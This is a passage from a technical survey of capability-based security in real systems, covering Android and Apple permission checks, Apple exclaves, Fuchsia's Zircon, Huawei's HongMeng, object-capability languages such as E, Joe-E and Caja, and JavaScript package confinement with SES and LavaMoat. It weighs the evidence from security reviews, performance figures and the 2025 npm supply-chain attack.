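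Many programs can obtain a reference to a service, so holding one proves little about what a program is allowed to do. Android normally gives each app its own user ID, and the Binder driver attaches the caller's ID to every call. When an app requests the phone's location, the location service checks whether the user has granted that ID the location permission. On Apple's systems, the kernel can add the sender's security token to a message, and services use this kind of information to look up the sender's entitlements. An entitlement is a statement in a program's code signature that it may use a particular feature, and Apple decides which developers may include the sensitive ones. In KeyKOS, by contrast, the recipient of a message could not identify the sender and had to rely on the key.

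Apple also restricts how some capabilities move. A process's control port gives its holder almost complete power over that process, and Apple can have the kernel create control ports whose send rights cannot leave the process. Another setting, in the XNU source file *ipc_port.h*, makes a port reject messages that contain port rights. According to *Mach IPC Security concepts*, also in the XNU source, the kernel assigns each process a fixed policy that depends partly on whether the process is part of the system or has a browser's entitlements.

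The same document describes a guard against confused deputies. If a program accidentally releases the last right to its own control port, the kernel may reuse that port's number for a different port, and the program could then send sensitive requests to the wrong place. To prevent this, the kernel "pins" these rights so that the program cannot release them. If a process tries to release one, the kernel terminates the process if it is specially hardened and otherwise returns an error.

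### What the identity checks cost

Identity checks make delegation harder. Suppose an Android app has the location permission, and its developer wants to move the map code into a confined process with no permissions of its own. Giving that process a handle for the location service would not help, because the service would check the process's ID and refuse the request. The main app has to fetch the location and pass it on.

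The checks also make confused deputies possible again. If an app with access to the user's contacts answers requests from other apps, the contacts service receives only the ID of the app that calls it. An app without permission can then get the contacts through a carelessly written one, much as a user reached Tymshare's billing file through the compiler. The same risk arises when Android services call one another. A service can call `clearCallingIdentity()` to continue under its own identity instead of its caller's, which resembles Tymshare's system call for switching between two authorities, but the programmer has to use it in the right places.

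Permissions also apply to a whole app, so an advertising library inside a weather app has ambient authority to use the location permission that the user granted for the forecast.

Apple and Google had good reasons to accept these drawbacks. People want to see which apps can use the microphone and to change their minds later. A service that checks a list of permissions can refuse an app's next request without anyone finding the references the app already holds. IBM put authority into user profiles on the System/38 for the same reason. A central policy also lets Apple or Google apply a new restriction to millions of existing apps.

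However, users can give consent without granting a permission to the whole app. Android's photo picker is a system window in which the user selects pictures for an app. The app can then access only those pictures and needs no permission to read the photo library. Android still records the choice under the app's user ID, but the app receives a file descriptor when it opens a picture. This approach works for things a user can select, but is less suitable for continuing access, such as a navigation app's use of location, where a permission the user can later withdraw is more practical.

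### SPTM and exclaves

Entitlements and Mach ports rely on the XNU kernel, so an attacker who controls it could bypass them. Apple has been moving sensitive functions out of XNU's reach in stages. In 2017 it introduced the Page Protection Layer, the only code that could change the page tables, which determine what memory each part of the system can use. The Secure Page Table Monitor (SPTM), released in 2023, replaced that layer on devices with an A15 or M2 chip or newer. SPTM has more privilege than XNU, which must call it to change the page tables. Another component, the Trusted Execution Monitor, verifies code signatures and entitlements. Steffin and Classen worked out much of this by reverse engineering, since Apple had published very little.

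SPTM is not a capability system, although some of its vocabulary resembles seL4's. In seL4, a program may retype memory if it holds a capability for it. SPTM assigns each block of memory a type and checks which domain, such as XNU or the Trusted Execution Monitor, is requesting to change that type. The rules are in fixed tables, so this part of the design is closer to an ACL.

Exclaves are components that Apple isolates from the XNU kernel so that they stay protected even if an attacker takes it over. The Eclectic Light Company's *Do M4 chips have a new security processor?* (2025) dates the first public description to August 2023, when Dataflow Forensics examined a test version of iOS 17. Apple later released source code that gave more detail. An analysis quoted in *Apple Exclaves* found that Apple defines the exclave resources when it builds the operating system, identifies them by name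 or number, and groups them into domains. At the time, exclaves were active only on devices with M4 and A18 chips, so they protected far fewer than 2.5 billion devices.

The exclaves run on a separate microkernel, which Apple calls the Secure Kernel or cL4. The Recon conference abstract *Beyond XNU* (2026) describes them as isolated components that XNU can reach only through defined interfaces. XNU uses Mach ports for some of this communication, and Steffin and Classen also found message buffers in the style of seL4. They also examined the indicator that shows when the camera or microphone is on. If it works as intended, spyware that controlled XNU could not record without the indicator appearing. They base their conclusion that the new architecture improves security on its structure rather than on attempts to defeat it.

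The origin of cL4 is less certain. Claburn reports in The Register that a researcher known as Random Augustine found the name "cL4" in the kernel file. The name may refer to a kernel that Apple derived from an older L4 kernel for its security processor, but the message structures look more like seL4's. Antid0te's *Is the Secure Kernel really secure?* reproduces error messages from the kernel that include the file name `obj_untyped.c`, which suggests that cL4 has something like seL4's untyped memory. This evidence does not show that Apple used seL4's code or that exclaves receive their authority as capabilities.

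Even if Apple did start from seL4, seL4's proofs evidently do not cover cL4. Stefan Esser of Antid0te altered an exclave component in a test environment so that it passed an invalid address to the kernel, and the kernel crashed. seL4's correctness proof rules out such a crash in verified code. Esser did not think an attacker could use this flaw to take control, but he also found that cL4 lacked some common protections, such as loading at an unpredictable address.

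## Product histories: Fuchsia's Zircon and Huawei's HongMeng

Google and Huawei have each put a new capability-based kernel into consumer products. Google's Zircon is the kernel of Fuchsia, an operating system for smart displays, and Huawei's HongMeng kernel runs in routers, cars and phones. Android combines Binder's object references with user IDs and permissions, whereas Fuchsia's designers excluded ambient authority from the start. Huawei's engineers also started with capabilities but bypassed them where using them made phones too slow.

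### How a Fuchsia program gets its authority

A Zircon program refers to kernel objects by handles, and each handle carries a set of rights. The rights listed in Fuchsia's documentation include reading, writing, duplicating the handle and transferring it to another process. To give another process read-only access to a block of memory, a program duplicates its handle without the right to write and sends the duplicate. Capsicum added a way to restrict the rights of Unix file descriptors similarly.

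A new process has no handles. Its creator starts it with `zx_process_start()`, which transfers one handle to it, usually for a channel that delivers the rest. According to Fuchsia's reference page for the call, a process started without a handle can never get one to any object shared outside the process.

Zircon has no system call that opens a file or a service by a global name. Programs still use file paths, but each process assembles its own namespace from directory handles that its creator supplied, so the same path can lead to different directories in two processes. A program that was never given a directory containing the user's photos has no path to them.

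Fuchsia's developers also specify rights in the definitions of the interfaces between programs. Before *RFC-0028* proposed this, they could record these rights only in comments. Under the proposal, the sender's software removes any rights the interface does not list, and the receiver's software checks that the required rights have arrived.

### How a manifest routes a service

Most Fuchsia developers do not pass these first handles themselves. They package a program as a component, with a manifest that declares which capabilities it uses and which it provides. One example is `factory_reset`, which restores a device to its original state. It uses protocols from `tee_manager`, the component that gives access to the trusted execution environment, an isolated area for sensitive work. The route works like this:

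1. The manifest of `tee_manager` exposes the protocols to its parent component.
2. The parent's manifest offers them to `factory_reset`.
3. The manifest of `factory_reset` lists them among the protocols it uses.
4. When `factory_reset` starts, the component manager places them in its namespace. When it opens one, the component manager follows the route and connects it to `tee_manager`.

Without the offer in the second step, `factory_reset` could not reach the protocols even if it had their names, whereas on Android a name is usually enough to get a reference.

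Developers have to keep Fuchsia's manifests consistent across products. On some builds, `tee_manager` does not expose certain protocols that were routed from it, which caused errors when `factory_reset` started. According to Fuchsia's January 2026 release notes, the developers fixed this by routing the protocols to "void" on those builds, which explicitly declares that no provider exists.

### Fuchsia's products

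Chris McKillop, who led Fuchsia's engineering, started the project in about 2015. 9to5Google reported his departure from Google in 2022. Fuchsia first launched as an update for existing first-generation Nest Hub smart displays. Google sent it to preview users in May 2021 and began the general release that August, according to The Verge's *Google’s Fuchsia OS is rolling out to every first-gen Nest Hub*. The Nest Hub Max followed in 2022 and the second-generation Nest Hub in 2023, according to 9to5Google's *Fuchsia*.

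Most users probably didn't notice the change. Thurrott's *Google Rolls Out Fuchsia OS to First-Generation Nest Hub* attributes this largely to Flutter, Google's cross-platform toolkit, which the company had used to build the display's interface. The updates are good evidence that a capability kernel can replace Linux in a finished consumer product. They are weaker evidence that it could do so in phones or laptops, because a smart display needs few applications and Google controls most of its software.

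The project then shrank. In early 2023, Google laid off at least 16% of the roughly 400 people on the Fuchsia team, and a source told 9to5Google that the final figure was above 20%. Later that year the team removed its code for smart speakers, including the Nest Audio and Nest Mini. Google also gave up on bringing the full Chrome browser to Fuchsia.

Google has documented few of the reasons for its decisions about Fuchsia. According to Android Authority's *Google says Fuchsia is about 'pushing the state of the art'* (2019), Hiroshi Lockheimer, then head of Android and Chrome, described Fuchsia that year as an attempt to advance the state of the art on many kinds of device. OSNews predicted that it would replace Android and Chrome OS. When the Fuchsia team dropped the smart speakers, it marked the hardware "unsupported" and gave no reason. 9to5Google's *Google abandons work to move Assistant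 smart speakers to Fuchsia* suggests the layoffs and a chip that did not meet Fuchsia's processor requirements as possible factors. OSNews speculates that managers considered Android and Chrome OS good enough. Neither publication cites capabilities as a factor.

### Starnix, microfuchsia and the position in 2026

Starnix is a layer that lets unmodified Linux programs run on Fuchsia. It carries out their Linux system calls using Fuchsia's services. It also has to reproduce the Linux access rules that the programs expect, which gives them ambient authority again within the Linux environment. Fuchsia's release notes of July 2026 list fixes for flaws in Starnix's handling of user and group IDs that let a program gain extra privileges. Fuchsia's capabilities should still limit what Starnix as a whole can reach, but they do not separate the Linux programs inside it from one another.

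Much of the recent work on Starnix concerns Android software. The July release made Binder faster and let Android applications follow changes in a device's USB connection. The January notes cover smart displays and unnamed "other products", so Google may have further uses in mind. But the work on Android is not proof that Google plans a Fuchsia phone.

In 2024 Google began microfuchsia, a version of Fuchsia for virtual machines. It is meant to run under software such as pKVM, which isolates sensitive work on Android devices. OSNews quotes Mishaal Rahman of Android Authority, who thought microfuchsia might replace the small version of Android that does this work. Google's code supports the description of microfuchsia, but the intended use is Rahman's inference.

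Fuchsia was still in active development in 2026, with releases in January, April and July, but its devices were ageing. In October the Nest Hub family received a minor update (Schoon, 2026, *Google rolling out minor Nest Hub update*). The second-generation Nest Hub and the Nest Hub Max were out of stock at Google's own store that month, and a successor was only a rumour (Snyder, 2026, *5 things Google’s rumored Home Display should steal from the Apple HomeView*). For its new Googlebook laptops, Google replaced the Linux kernel used in Chromebooks with Android's (Barr, 2026, *You Have Every Reason to Distrust Googlebooks*). Android's kernel is also Linux, so Google chose not to use Zircon in its newest computers.

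### Where capabilities slowed HongMeng

Huawei started the HongMeng project in about 2017. *Microkernel Goes General* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2024) explains how the project's engineers adapted a microkernel for phones. The core kernel has about 90,000 lines of code, and file systems, drivers and memory management are separate services. As in seL4, a service identifies a capability by a slot number, and only the kernel can access the object the capability refers to.

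This arrangement caused trouble with page faults. When a program first uses a newly allocated piece of memory, the processor finds no physical page there and signals a fault. HongMeng originally handled it as follows:

1. The kernel received the fault and sent a message to the memory manager, a service outside the kernel.
2. The memory manager checked the address and chose a free page.
3. It returned to the kernel, which updated the page table.
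4. The program continued.

Phones averaged 27,000 such faults per second, and handling them took 4% of app startup time. In the worst published comparison, handling a fault took 3.4 times as long as on Linux.

The engineers solved this with address tokens. They put each kernel object on its own physical page, or grouped small objects with the same permissions on one page. To grant access, the kernel maps the page into a service's address space, and the address then serves as the token. The service can read the object directly. It can also change the object directly if it has read-write access; if its access is read-only, it must ask the kernel to make changes, and the kernel checks each request. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a direct read took 6 processor cycles and a direct write 10, compared with 866 for access through a HongMeng capability and 526 on seL4.

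With address tokens, the memory manager can give the kernel free pages in advance. When a fault occurs, the kernel maps one of these pages and logs the mapping for the memory manager to read later. The table gives times in nanoseconds for faults caused by reading or writing new memory. Kirin 9000 is a Huawei phone chip.

| Fault | HongMeng, memory manager involved | HongMeng, kernel alone | Linux |
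|---|---|---|---|
| Read, Raspberry Pi 4 | 848 | 244 | 395 |
| Write, Raspberry Pi 4 | 1,162 | 772 | 656 |
| Read, Kirin 9000 | 1,851 | 456 | 551 |
| Write, Kirin 9000 | 4,156 | 1,816 | 1,921 |

The new method was faster than Linux in three of the four cases. The 3.4-fold slowdown applied to reads on the phone chip, where writes took 2.2 times as long as on Linux. Neither figure isolates the slowdown caused by capabilities. Chen and colleagues attribute the delay mainly to calling the memory manager, which is necessary because a microkernel keeps memory-management decisions outside the kernel. EROS handled page faults quickly in 1999, although its hardware and tests differed from HongMeng's. Capabilities made HongMeng's delay worse because the memory manager could not update the page table itself.

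### What Huawei gave up

Address tokens lack two features of HongMeng's capabilities. Once the kernel has mapped an object's page for writing, it cannot allow some operations on that object and forbid others. Unlike seL4, it also cannot revoke a whole chain of grants at once. Chen and colleagues say they rarely needed this because each of the affected objects has a fixed owner.

HongMeng lets services write directly only to objects whose contents cannot corrupt the kernel, which limits the damage a faulty service could do. For example, these objects must not contain pointers, and the kernel checks the values it reads from them. Services might still learn internal details of the kernel that could help an attacker. Only operating-system services get the tokens, and HongMeng keeps its ordinary capabilities alongside them.

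An address token is close to a capability, because a service can reach only the pages the kernel has mapped for it and cannot create mappings itself. EROS used page tables in a similar way for programs' memory. Huawei therefore gave up some precision and control over revocation, but it did not replace capabilities with ACLs.

Other changes weakened the isolation between services. On phones, several services run in the kernel's address space, where lighter hardware barriers separate them. Huawei also merged the phone's file system with its memory manager. Together with a shared cache, the merger cut the time for one kind of file-related fault from 7,092 cycles to 3,785, close to the 3,432 on Linux. However, an attacker who takes over either component now controls both. In cars and in the trusted execution environment of phones, where security or safety matters more than speed, all services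 stay in separate address spaces.

### Drivers, applications and business decisions

HongMeng's figures also show that much of a new operating system has nothing to do with access control. A router needed fewer than 20 drivers, but phones and cars needed more than 700. Chen and colleagues estimate that rewriting those drivers would have taken over 5,000 person-years. HongMeng instead runs Linux drivers in a container that supplies the parts of Linux they need. Most work unchanged, and Huawei wrote faster versions of the critical parts of a few.

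A layer in the kernel's address space receives applications' Linux system calls and redirects them to HongMeng's services. It keeps the table of file descriptors in one place, which makes it easier to support calls such as `fork()`, which copies a running process. In a benchmark, `fork()` still took about four times as long as on Linux, but the 30 most popular apps started 17% faster on average. Chen and colleagues attribute the faster starts mainly to a lighter processing load and Huawei's own scheduling. The comparison was with a version of Linux that Huawei had tuned for earlier products, which makes it a fairer test than one against standard Linux, but Huawei employees ran it.

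By July 2024, HongMeng was on tens of millions of devices. Chen and colleagues do not break the total down by device type, and they count the trusted execution environment among HongMeng's uses, so some of the phones may have run HongMeng only in that environment. The figure also predates HarmonyOS NEXT, Huawei's phone operating system separate from Android, which launched in October 2024, according to PPC Land.

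HongMeng is therefore better evidence than Fuchsia about the capability model itself. Its engineers identified an operation that capabilities slowed down, changed it and measured the result. Fuchsia's history is mostly a record of product decisions, for which Google has published few reasons. Speed could have influenced those decisions, though Google has not cited it as a reason for dropping a product. Chen and colleagues state that messages between programs are several times slower on Zircon than on the kernels they tested, but they took this from earlier research because Zircon could not run on their test board.

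Huawei invested because it wanted its own phone operating system, separate from Android, while Google already had two successful systems based on Linux. These circumstances probably explain more about how many devices run each system than any difference between the kernels.

Capabilities make compatibility harder, as Ts'o argued in 1999, but any new kernel would have needed drivers, and one built around ACLs would also have needed a compatibility layer to run unmodified Linux programs. Chen and colleagues advise developers to provide that compatibility first and move applications to native interfaces gradually. Until applications move, they gain little from the underlying capabilities, as was the case for CMS programs on KeyKOS.

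## Security reviews: capability languages from E to Google Caja

Fuchsia and HongMeng use capabilities to separate processes. An object-capability language uses them to separate the parts of a single program, so that a third-party image decoder can use only the objects its caller has given it. Few programmers have worked in such languages. The best evidence about them comes from security reviews and from the flaws that outsiders found in Caja, Google's system for confining JavaScript.

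### A read-only wrapper in place of a file

Suppose a program wants an untrusted component to count the words in a report but not to change it. In a language that resembles Java, the programmer could write a wrapper around the file object:

```
final class ReadOnlyFile {
    private final File file;
    ReadOnlyFile(File file) { this.file = file; }
    String read() { return file.read(); }
}
```

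The program has a `File` object called `report` and calls `countWords(new ReadOnlyFile(report))`. The `countWords` function can call `read()`, which the wrapper forwards to the real file, but the wrapper has no method for writing. The wrapper provides attenuation without help from the operating system, and adding an off switch to it would also provide revocation.

The wrapper works only if the language closes every other route to the file. These routes include forged pointers, shared global variables and the standard library. In ordinary Java the component could ignore the wrapper and call `new File("report.txt")`, because the library opens any file the user can open. Java's reflection, which lets a program inspect its own objects, can also turn off the protection on private fields.

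### E: promises and references between machines

Mark Miller and others created the language E in 1997 at Electric Communities. In *Robust Composition*, Miller (2006) presents E as a language for programs whose components must cooperate even though some of them, or the machines they run on, may be malicious.

E divides objects into groups called vats, each of which does one thing at a time. A program can send a message to an object in another vat, including one on another machine, without waiting for the answer. For example, a shop's program might have a reference to a bank and want to know the balance of an account:

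1. The program asks the bank for the account. E immediately returns a promise, which is a placeholder for the answer.
2. The program sends a request for the balance to the promise, although the account has not arrived yet.
3. Both messages travel to the bank's machine. Once the bank has found the account, E delivers the second message to it.
4. The balance comes back, and E runs the code that the program had set aside for it.

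The program saves a round trip over the network. It also never stops to wait for another machine, so two machines cannot block each other by waiting. References between machines are capabilities too, and a program can send one to a third machine in a message. E encrypts the traffic between machines. E cannot enforce the language's rules on a remote machine, but a malicious machine can misuse only the references that objects on it have received.

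Miller and others also used E to build CapDesk, an experimental desktop and browser. *The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) explains its purpose using the game Solitaire. Solitaire needs to save the score in one file, but a fixed sandbox policy cannot name that file because the player has not chosen it yet. In CapDesk, choosing the file gives Solitaire access to it, as in Android's photo picker.

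### The DarpaBrowser review

DARPA paid for a security review of E, CapDesk and the DarpaBrowser, a web browser written in E. David Wagner of Berkeley and Dean Tribble completed the review in March 2002. The browser's design treated the component that draws web pages as potentially hostile, so the reviewers had to consider what a malicious version could access.

E ran on top of Java and used Java's libraries, which are full of ambient authority, so E's developers kept a database of the Java methods that E programs could call. Making such a list is called taming. The reviewers found that the developers had mistakenly allowed some unsafe methods, according to *Joe-E* (Mettler, Wagner and Close, 2010).

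The finding is credible because neither reviewer was hostile to the approach. Tribble has written about E with Miller, and Wagner later helped design a capability language. The flaws were in the list, not in E's rules for references, but that distinction helps users little because one wrongly permitted method can give a program access to the whole file system. The developers could remove the methods the reviewers found, but they could not be sure that such a long list contained no others.

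### Joe-E, a checked subset of Java

Wagner helped design Joe-E. Every Joe-E program is also a valid Java program, so programmers can keep their usual compiler and tools. A separate verifier reports anything in the source code that Joe-E forbids. For example, global variables may contain only data that can never change.

Some of the forbidden features look harmless. Java's `getParentFile()` returns the directory that contains a file, so a component given a single file could call it repeatedly to reach the root directory and, from there, every file on the disk. Another method opens a file inside a given directory, but if the caller supplies no directory, it accepts a path to any file on the machine. Joe-E has a wrapper that checks for this case before calling the method.

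Exceptions, the objects Java code uses to report failures, can leak capabilities too. Suppose Alice calls Bob, and Bob lends Chuck a capability that Alice must not have. If Chuck puts it in an exception that Bob does not catch, Alice receives the capability. Joe-E therefore allows only unchangeable data in exceptions. It also stops code from continuing after a serious error, because an attacker could use up the memory while another object was halfway through an update. Joe-E does not limit how much memory or processor time a component uses, so an untrusted component can still halt the program.

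These rules make reviews shorter. As an example, Mettler and colleagues implement money for an online game with two small classes, one for a currency and one for a purse. To check that players cannot create money, a reviewer has to read only those two classes, even if the rest of the program is malicious. In ordinary Java the reviewer would have to read the whole program, since any part of it could use reflection to change a balance.

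The largest test was Waterken, a server that runs web applications from people who do not trust one another inside a single Java process. It has about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 lines of ordinary Java, which is unrestricted and still needs a conventional review. Security reviewers traced which objects an application could reach through the references it received, then narrowed the result by reading the classes along the way. Mettler and colleagues found that this let reviewers concentrate on a small part of the code at a time, but they do not list the flaws the review found or say how long it took. No one reviewed an ordinary Java version for comparison.

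In *Fine-Grained Privilege Separation for Web Applications*, Krishnamurthy, Mettler and Wagner used an object-capability language to divide web applications into isolated components that reviewers could check. Two of them had also designed Joe-E, so the evidence that such languages make reviews easier comes largely from one group.

Mettler and colleagues acknowledge that most existing Java code is not valid Joe-E. They intended the language for new programs, although they converted an HTML parser of more than 10,000 lines. Programmers need training in capability design, or at least an expert who divides the system into modules for them. Joe-E also needed its own tamed library. Its designers checked each method and left out any whose safety they doubted. They concede that they may still have let an unsafe method through, and they call taming a substantial weakness of their approach.

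### Midori: a whole system without old libraries

Microsoft's Midori avoided taming because its engineers wrote the operating system, its libraries and its applications in a safe language of their own. They drew on KeyKOS and E, and some designers of those systems joined the team. A Midori program listed the capabilities it needed in a manifest, and the system determined which to pass to the program's `main` function. Many of these capabilities were objects, such as files, that belonged to other processes, so calling a method on one sent a message to the process that owned it.

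Even reading the time required a capability, a `Clock`, and a program's caller could supply a substitute that stopped working after some event. Duffy, who worked on the project, points out that a function with no clock and no other input or output always gives the same result for the same arguments, so the compiler can sometimes calculate the result in advance.

Developers took time to learn this style. Some collected capabilities in "big bags" and passed the whole bag around, which defeated least privilege much as Hydra's programmers had by giving procedures all rights. A component that needed 15 capabilities had an unwieldy constructor unless somebody grouped them sensibly. Inheritance also caused trouble, because a component that expected a plain `File` but received a `CloudFile` could convert it back and use the extra cloud functions. Midori's engineers therefore severely restricted such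 conversions.

*A Tale of Three Safeties* (Duffy, 2015) describes Midori's greatest contribution as proving that engineers can write an entire operating system in safe code without losing speed. That is an insider's judgement. Microsoft ended Midori in 2015, and Duffy says that the capability model got little real-world exposure. The team set up a few decoy machines to attract attackers and knew of no successful break-in, but this is weak evidence of security because skilled attackers had little reason to study a system that nobody used.

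### How Caja rewrote a script

Capabilities were more urgently needed in JavaScript than in Java, because web pages routinely combine code from several sources. Nagra and Samuel (2010), in *Beyond SOP*, list some of the ambient authority a script has in a browser, including reading cookies, contacting other servers and watching what the user types. Sites that accept material from outsiders, such as webmail services and wikis, therefore usually strip out all scripts. Miller, Samuel and colleagues (2008) designed Caja so that these sites could keep the scripts.

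Ben Laurie, who also helped to design Capsicum, announced the project in 2007. Financial Cryptography (2007) quotes his explanation that Caja restricts JavaScript to a large subset and compiles it into standard JavaScript. In its original form it worked roughly like this:

1. The site passed the outsider's HTML, style sheets and scripts to Caja's compiler.
2. The compiler rejected what it could not make safe. It added run-time checks to the rest and put the script inside a function that referred to nothing outside itself.
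3. The site's own page called this function and passed in the objects the script was allowed to use. These usually included a wrapper for one area of the page.
4. When the script changed its area, the wrapper removed dangerous HTML before passing the change to the browser.

The wrappers imitated the browser's normal interface, so many scripts could use them without changes. Nagra and Samuel saw this as practical because a site could grant broad authority at first and reduce it later, once its developers understood the threats.

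Google used Caja in Google Sites and in Apps Script, which people use to write small programs for Google Docs and other services. Yahoo adopted an early version for third-party applications in 2008 but later abandoned it.

The run-time checks slowed scripts down, especially in older browsers. Newer browsers had "strict mode", which removes some of JavaScript's dangerous features, and Caja could rely on it. In browsers without strict mode, Caja had to imitate it by rewriting the code. Scripts that used features outside the subset did not work until somebody changed them.

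### Proofs and flaws

Other companies were also trying to confine JavaScript. Facebook had FBJS, and ADsafe, a subset intended for advertisements, checked code without rewriting it. In 2009 Sergio Maffeis, John Mitchell and Ankur Taly compared both systems with a mathematical description of the whole language and found previously unknown vulnerabilities in them. JavaScript has many obscure ways to reach an object, and a designer who relies on memory to list the dangerous ones is likely to miss some.

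In *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications*, the same three researchers then proved that a JavaScript subset based on Caja was capability safe. The proof is good evidence for the core idea, but Caja was much larger than the subset. Google's developers also had to write a compiler, the wrappers, and filters for HTML and style sheets, and a mistake in any of them could let a script escape. The surrounding page could also let a script escape. If a site added its own method to JavaScript's built-in objects, for instance, a confined script might call that method and get back a powerful reference.

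Bug bounty hunter Michał Bentkowski began examining Caja after noticing that Apps Script used it. He found several vulnerabilities that could have let a malicious script run with the authority of the Google Docs or Google Developers sites, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Vulnerabilities in Caja Tool*. The vulnerabilities were serious because the confined script ran inside a page from Google's own site, with Caja as the main barrier.

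In April 2018 the Caja project published a security advisory about an optional feature of the mode for older browsers, which it had already deprecated. That October, people on its mailing list, *Google Caja Discuss*, were still considering how to stop a confined script from looping forever.

### Why Google retired Caja

Google archived Caja on 31 January 2021. According to Google's notice, nobody had kept the project up to date with research on web security, and as a result its own engineers and outsiders had reported several vulnerabilities. Some products still used the code, including Jupyter Notebook, a popular programming tool. Later that year, attackers could use a publicly known way around Caja to run code on the computers of people who opened a malicious file in Jupyter Notebook (NIST's *CVE-2021-32798*). Jupyter used Caja only to clean up untrusted input, so this flaw is evidence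 of the danger of abandoned software more than of any weakness in object capabilities.

Google did not explain in the notice why it had stopped investing in Caja, but one likely reason is that browsers now had a good enough alternative. A page can put foreign content in a frame, a separate page inside the first, and newer browsers let the site block the frame from actions such as opening windows or submitting forms. Google made these frames the default for new Apps Script projects in November 2015 and for all projects in July 2016. It told developers that frames ran faster than Caja and imposed far fewer restrictions. Browser makers also maintain the frames, whereas Caja's developers had to react to every new browser feature that might give scripts another way to escape.

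The switch in Apps Script is strong evidence for this explanation, at least within Google. Yahoo gave up on Caja years earlier, so such frames cannot explain its decision, and the early version's immaturity is a more plausible cause. The flaws probably also contributed to Google's decision, but Google had patched flaws before and could have kept doing so if it had still needed Caja.

Frames suit a script that needs its own area of the page and little contact with the rest. They communicate by sending copies of data, so a page cannot directly pass a frame a reference to one of its objects, as it could with Caja. Frames also don't help a program that loads hundreds of outside libraries and has to call their functions directly. According to the retrospective *Google Caja*, some of Caja's designers continued the work for such uses as Hardened JavaScript.

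## Production use: Hardened JavaScript and LavaMoat

Hardened JavaScript, Caja's successor, confines parts of a program without putting them in separate frames. Most applications that use it load a library called SES (Secure ECMAScript, after the formal name of the JavaScript standard). The makers of the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask built LavaMoat on SES to confine the third-party packages in an application.

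These packages are a serious risk because JavaScript developers use so many of them. *NodeShield* (Cornelissen and Balliu, 2025) cites research showing that using a package from npm, the main public registry, means trusting on average 79 other packages from 40 maintainers. Each package normally has ambient authority to do anything the application can do.

### Lockdown, compartments and hardened objects

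Suppose a wallet uses a third-party package, `format-amount`, to display sums of money, and an attacker publishes a new version that steals the user's key. In ordinary JavaScript, the package could read the key from the wallet's storage and send it to the attacker with `fetch()`, the browser's function for contacting servers. It could also replace a built-in method that all the code shares, such as the one that joins a list into text. If the wallet later used that method on the key, the replacement would receive a copy.

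Hardened JavaScript blocks both routes with three operations, which the library's documentation, *SES*, describes:

1. The wallet calls `lockdown()`, which freezes the shared built-in objects so that no code can replace their methods. Powerful functions such as `fetch()` stay available to the wallet's own code.
2. The wallet creates a `Compartment` and runs the package in it. The compartment has its own global variables, which at first give no access to the network or to storage. They also omit the current time and random numbers, which programs could use to signal to one another. The wallet adds only what the package needs.
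3. Before sharing an object with the package, the wallet calls `harden()`. This freezes the object and everything reachable through its properties, so the package cannot replace a method that other code will call.

The malicious `format-amount` can no longer read storage, and its attempt to replace the built-in method causes an error. Even if the wallet passed it the key by mistake, the package would have no `fetch()` to send the key with. It could still display the wrong amount, because confinement does not check whether a package's output is correct.

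Hardening an object freezes its properties, but other state can still change. A hardened counter can still increase its count if the count is stored in a variable rather than a property. Anyone who holds a hardened `Map`, JavaScript's standard lookup table, can still change its entries, so a programmer who shares one may grant more authority than intended.

As with Joe-E, a confined package can still run forever or use up memory. In Safari's JavaScript engine, it may also be able to read the call stack, which can reveal file paths. The trusted computing base includes the JavaScript engine and all code that runs before `lockdown()`, so an application has to load SES first.

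### How LavaMoat generates a policy

Few developers would create a compartment by hand for each of several hundred packages. LavaMoat automates the work:

1. It analyzes the code of every package and records which global variables, system modules and other packages each one uses. It saves the result in a file called `policy.json`.
2. The developer reviews this file and records any changes in a second file, which takes precedence.
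3. When the application runs, LavaMoat puts each package in a compartment that contains only what the policy lists.
4. When the developer adds or updates a package, LavaMoat generates a new policy for review.

In an example from LavaMoat's *Using Policies*, the arithmetic package `bn.js` gets only `Buffer`, which handles raw data. The package that uses `bn.js` may also write to the console and set the program's exit code. A policy can allow a single function, such as the one for reading files, without the rest of the file system module. LavaMoat identifies each package by its path through the application's dependencies, so another package cannot gain a trusted package's permissions by copying its name.

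The policy is a list, like the manifest of a Fuchsia component, but LavaMoat enforces it by controlling which references enter each compartment. Developers can therefore use LavaMoat without learning to program with capabilities. However, the permissions are fairly coarse. A package allowed to use `fetch()`, for example, can contact any server. To restrict it to one server, the developer would have to write a wrapper.

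### When the policy is too generous

A generated policy records what a package does, which may be more than it should do. Obici warns in *How to survive supply-chain attacks* that a policy generated while a malicious version is installed may grant the malware the access it needs. The developer then has to notice, for example, that a text-formatting package has permission to write files. LavaMoat also does not restrict the application's own code.

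Giving a package too little access is a safer error, because the package merely fails. Cornelissen and Balliu found an example when they tested their system, NodeShield, on malware from a 2018 attack on the Copay wallet. Like LavaMoat, NodeShield generates permissions for each package, but it sorts them into seven broad groups. The malware's code was disguised, so NodeShield's analysis missed its use of files, the network and encryption. NodeShield blocked the malware when it tried to use them.

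Even a carefully reviewed policy cannot stop an attack that needs no new permissions. NodeShield stopped 66 of 67 malware samples, missing only an update to `node-ipc`, whose previous, harmless version already used files and the network. LavaMoat's finer policies might have limited `node-ipc` more tightly, but they could not have withheld functions that the harmless version needed. NodeShield's result is partly hypothetical, because many of the samples came from packages that were malicious from the start, and Cornelissen and Balliu assumed that a developer would refuse the permissions those packages needed.

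Reviewing permissions takes time, though perhaps not much. In six server projects, Cornelissen and Balliu found that updates to existing packages added, on average, fewer than one permission to review per dependency change. With newly added packages included, the average rose to between 0.7 and 13. LavaMoat's more detailed policies would probably require more review.

### The npm attack of September 2025

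On 8 September 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of 18 npm packages, which together had more than 2.6 billion downloads a week, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack Puts Billions of Weekly Downloads at Risk* (2025). One was `chalk`, which adds colour to text. The malware targeted websites that connect to a visitor's cryptocurrency wallet. It replaced the page's `fetch()` function to substitute the attacker's addresses for the real ones in data from servers. It also intercepted payment requests to the wallet and changed the recipient to whichever of the attacker's addresses looked most like the original.

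Obici, of the security firm OtterSec, ran the malicious `chalk` in a web application protected by LavaMoat. The policy came from the previous, harmless version and let `chalk` read only two properties, both describing the browser. The malware failed when it tried to replace `fetch()`, and it also had no permission to reach the wallet.

This test is realistic because it used real malware and the policy LavaMoat had generated. But the attacker had not designed the malware to get past LavaMoat, and OtterSec had already found ways to do so. Confinement would also have failed if the developer had regenerated the policy after installing the malicious version and missed the new permissions. A compromised package that legitimately needed access to the wallet would have been even more dangerous. For example, one MetaMask policy lets a package replace the `ethereum` variable that web pages use to reach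 the wallet.

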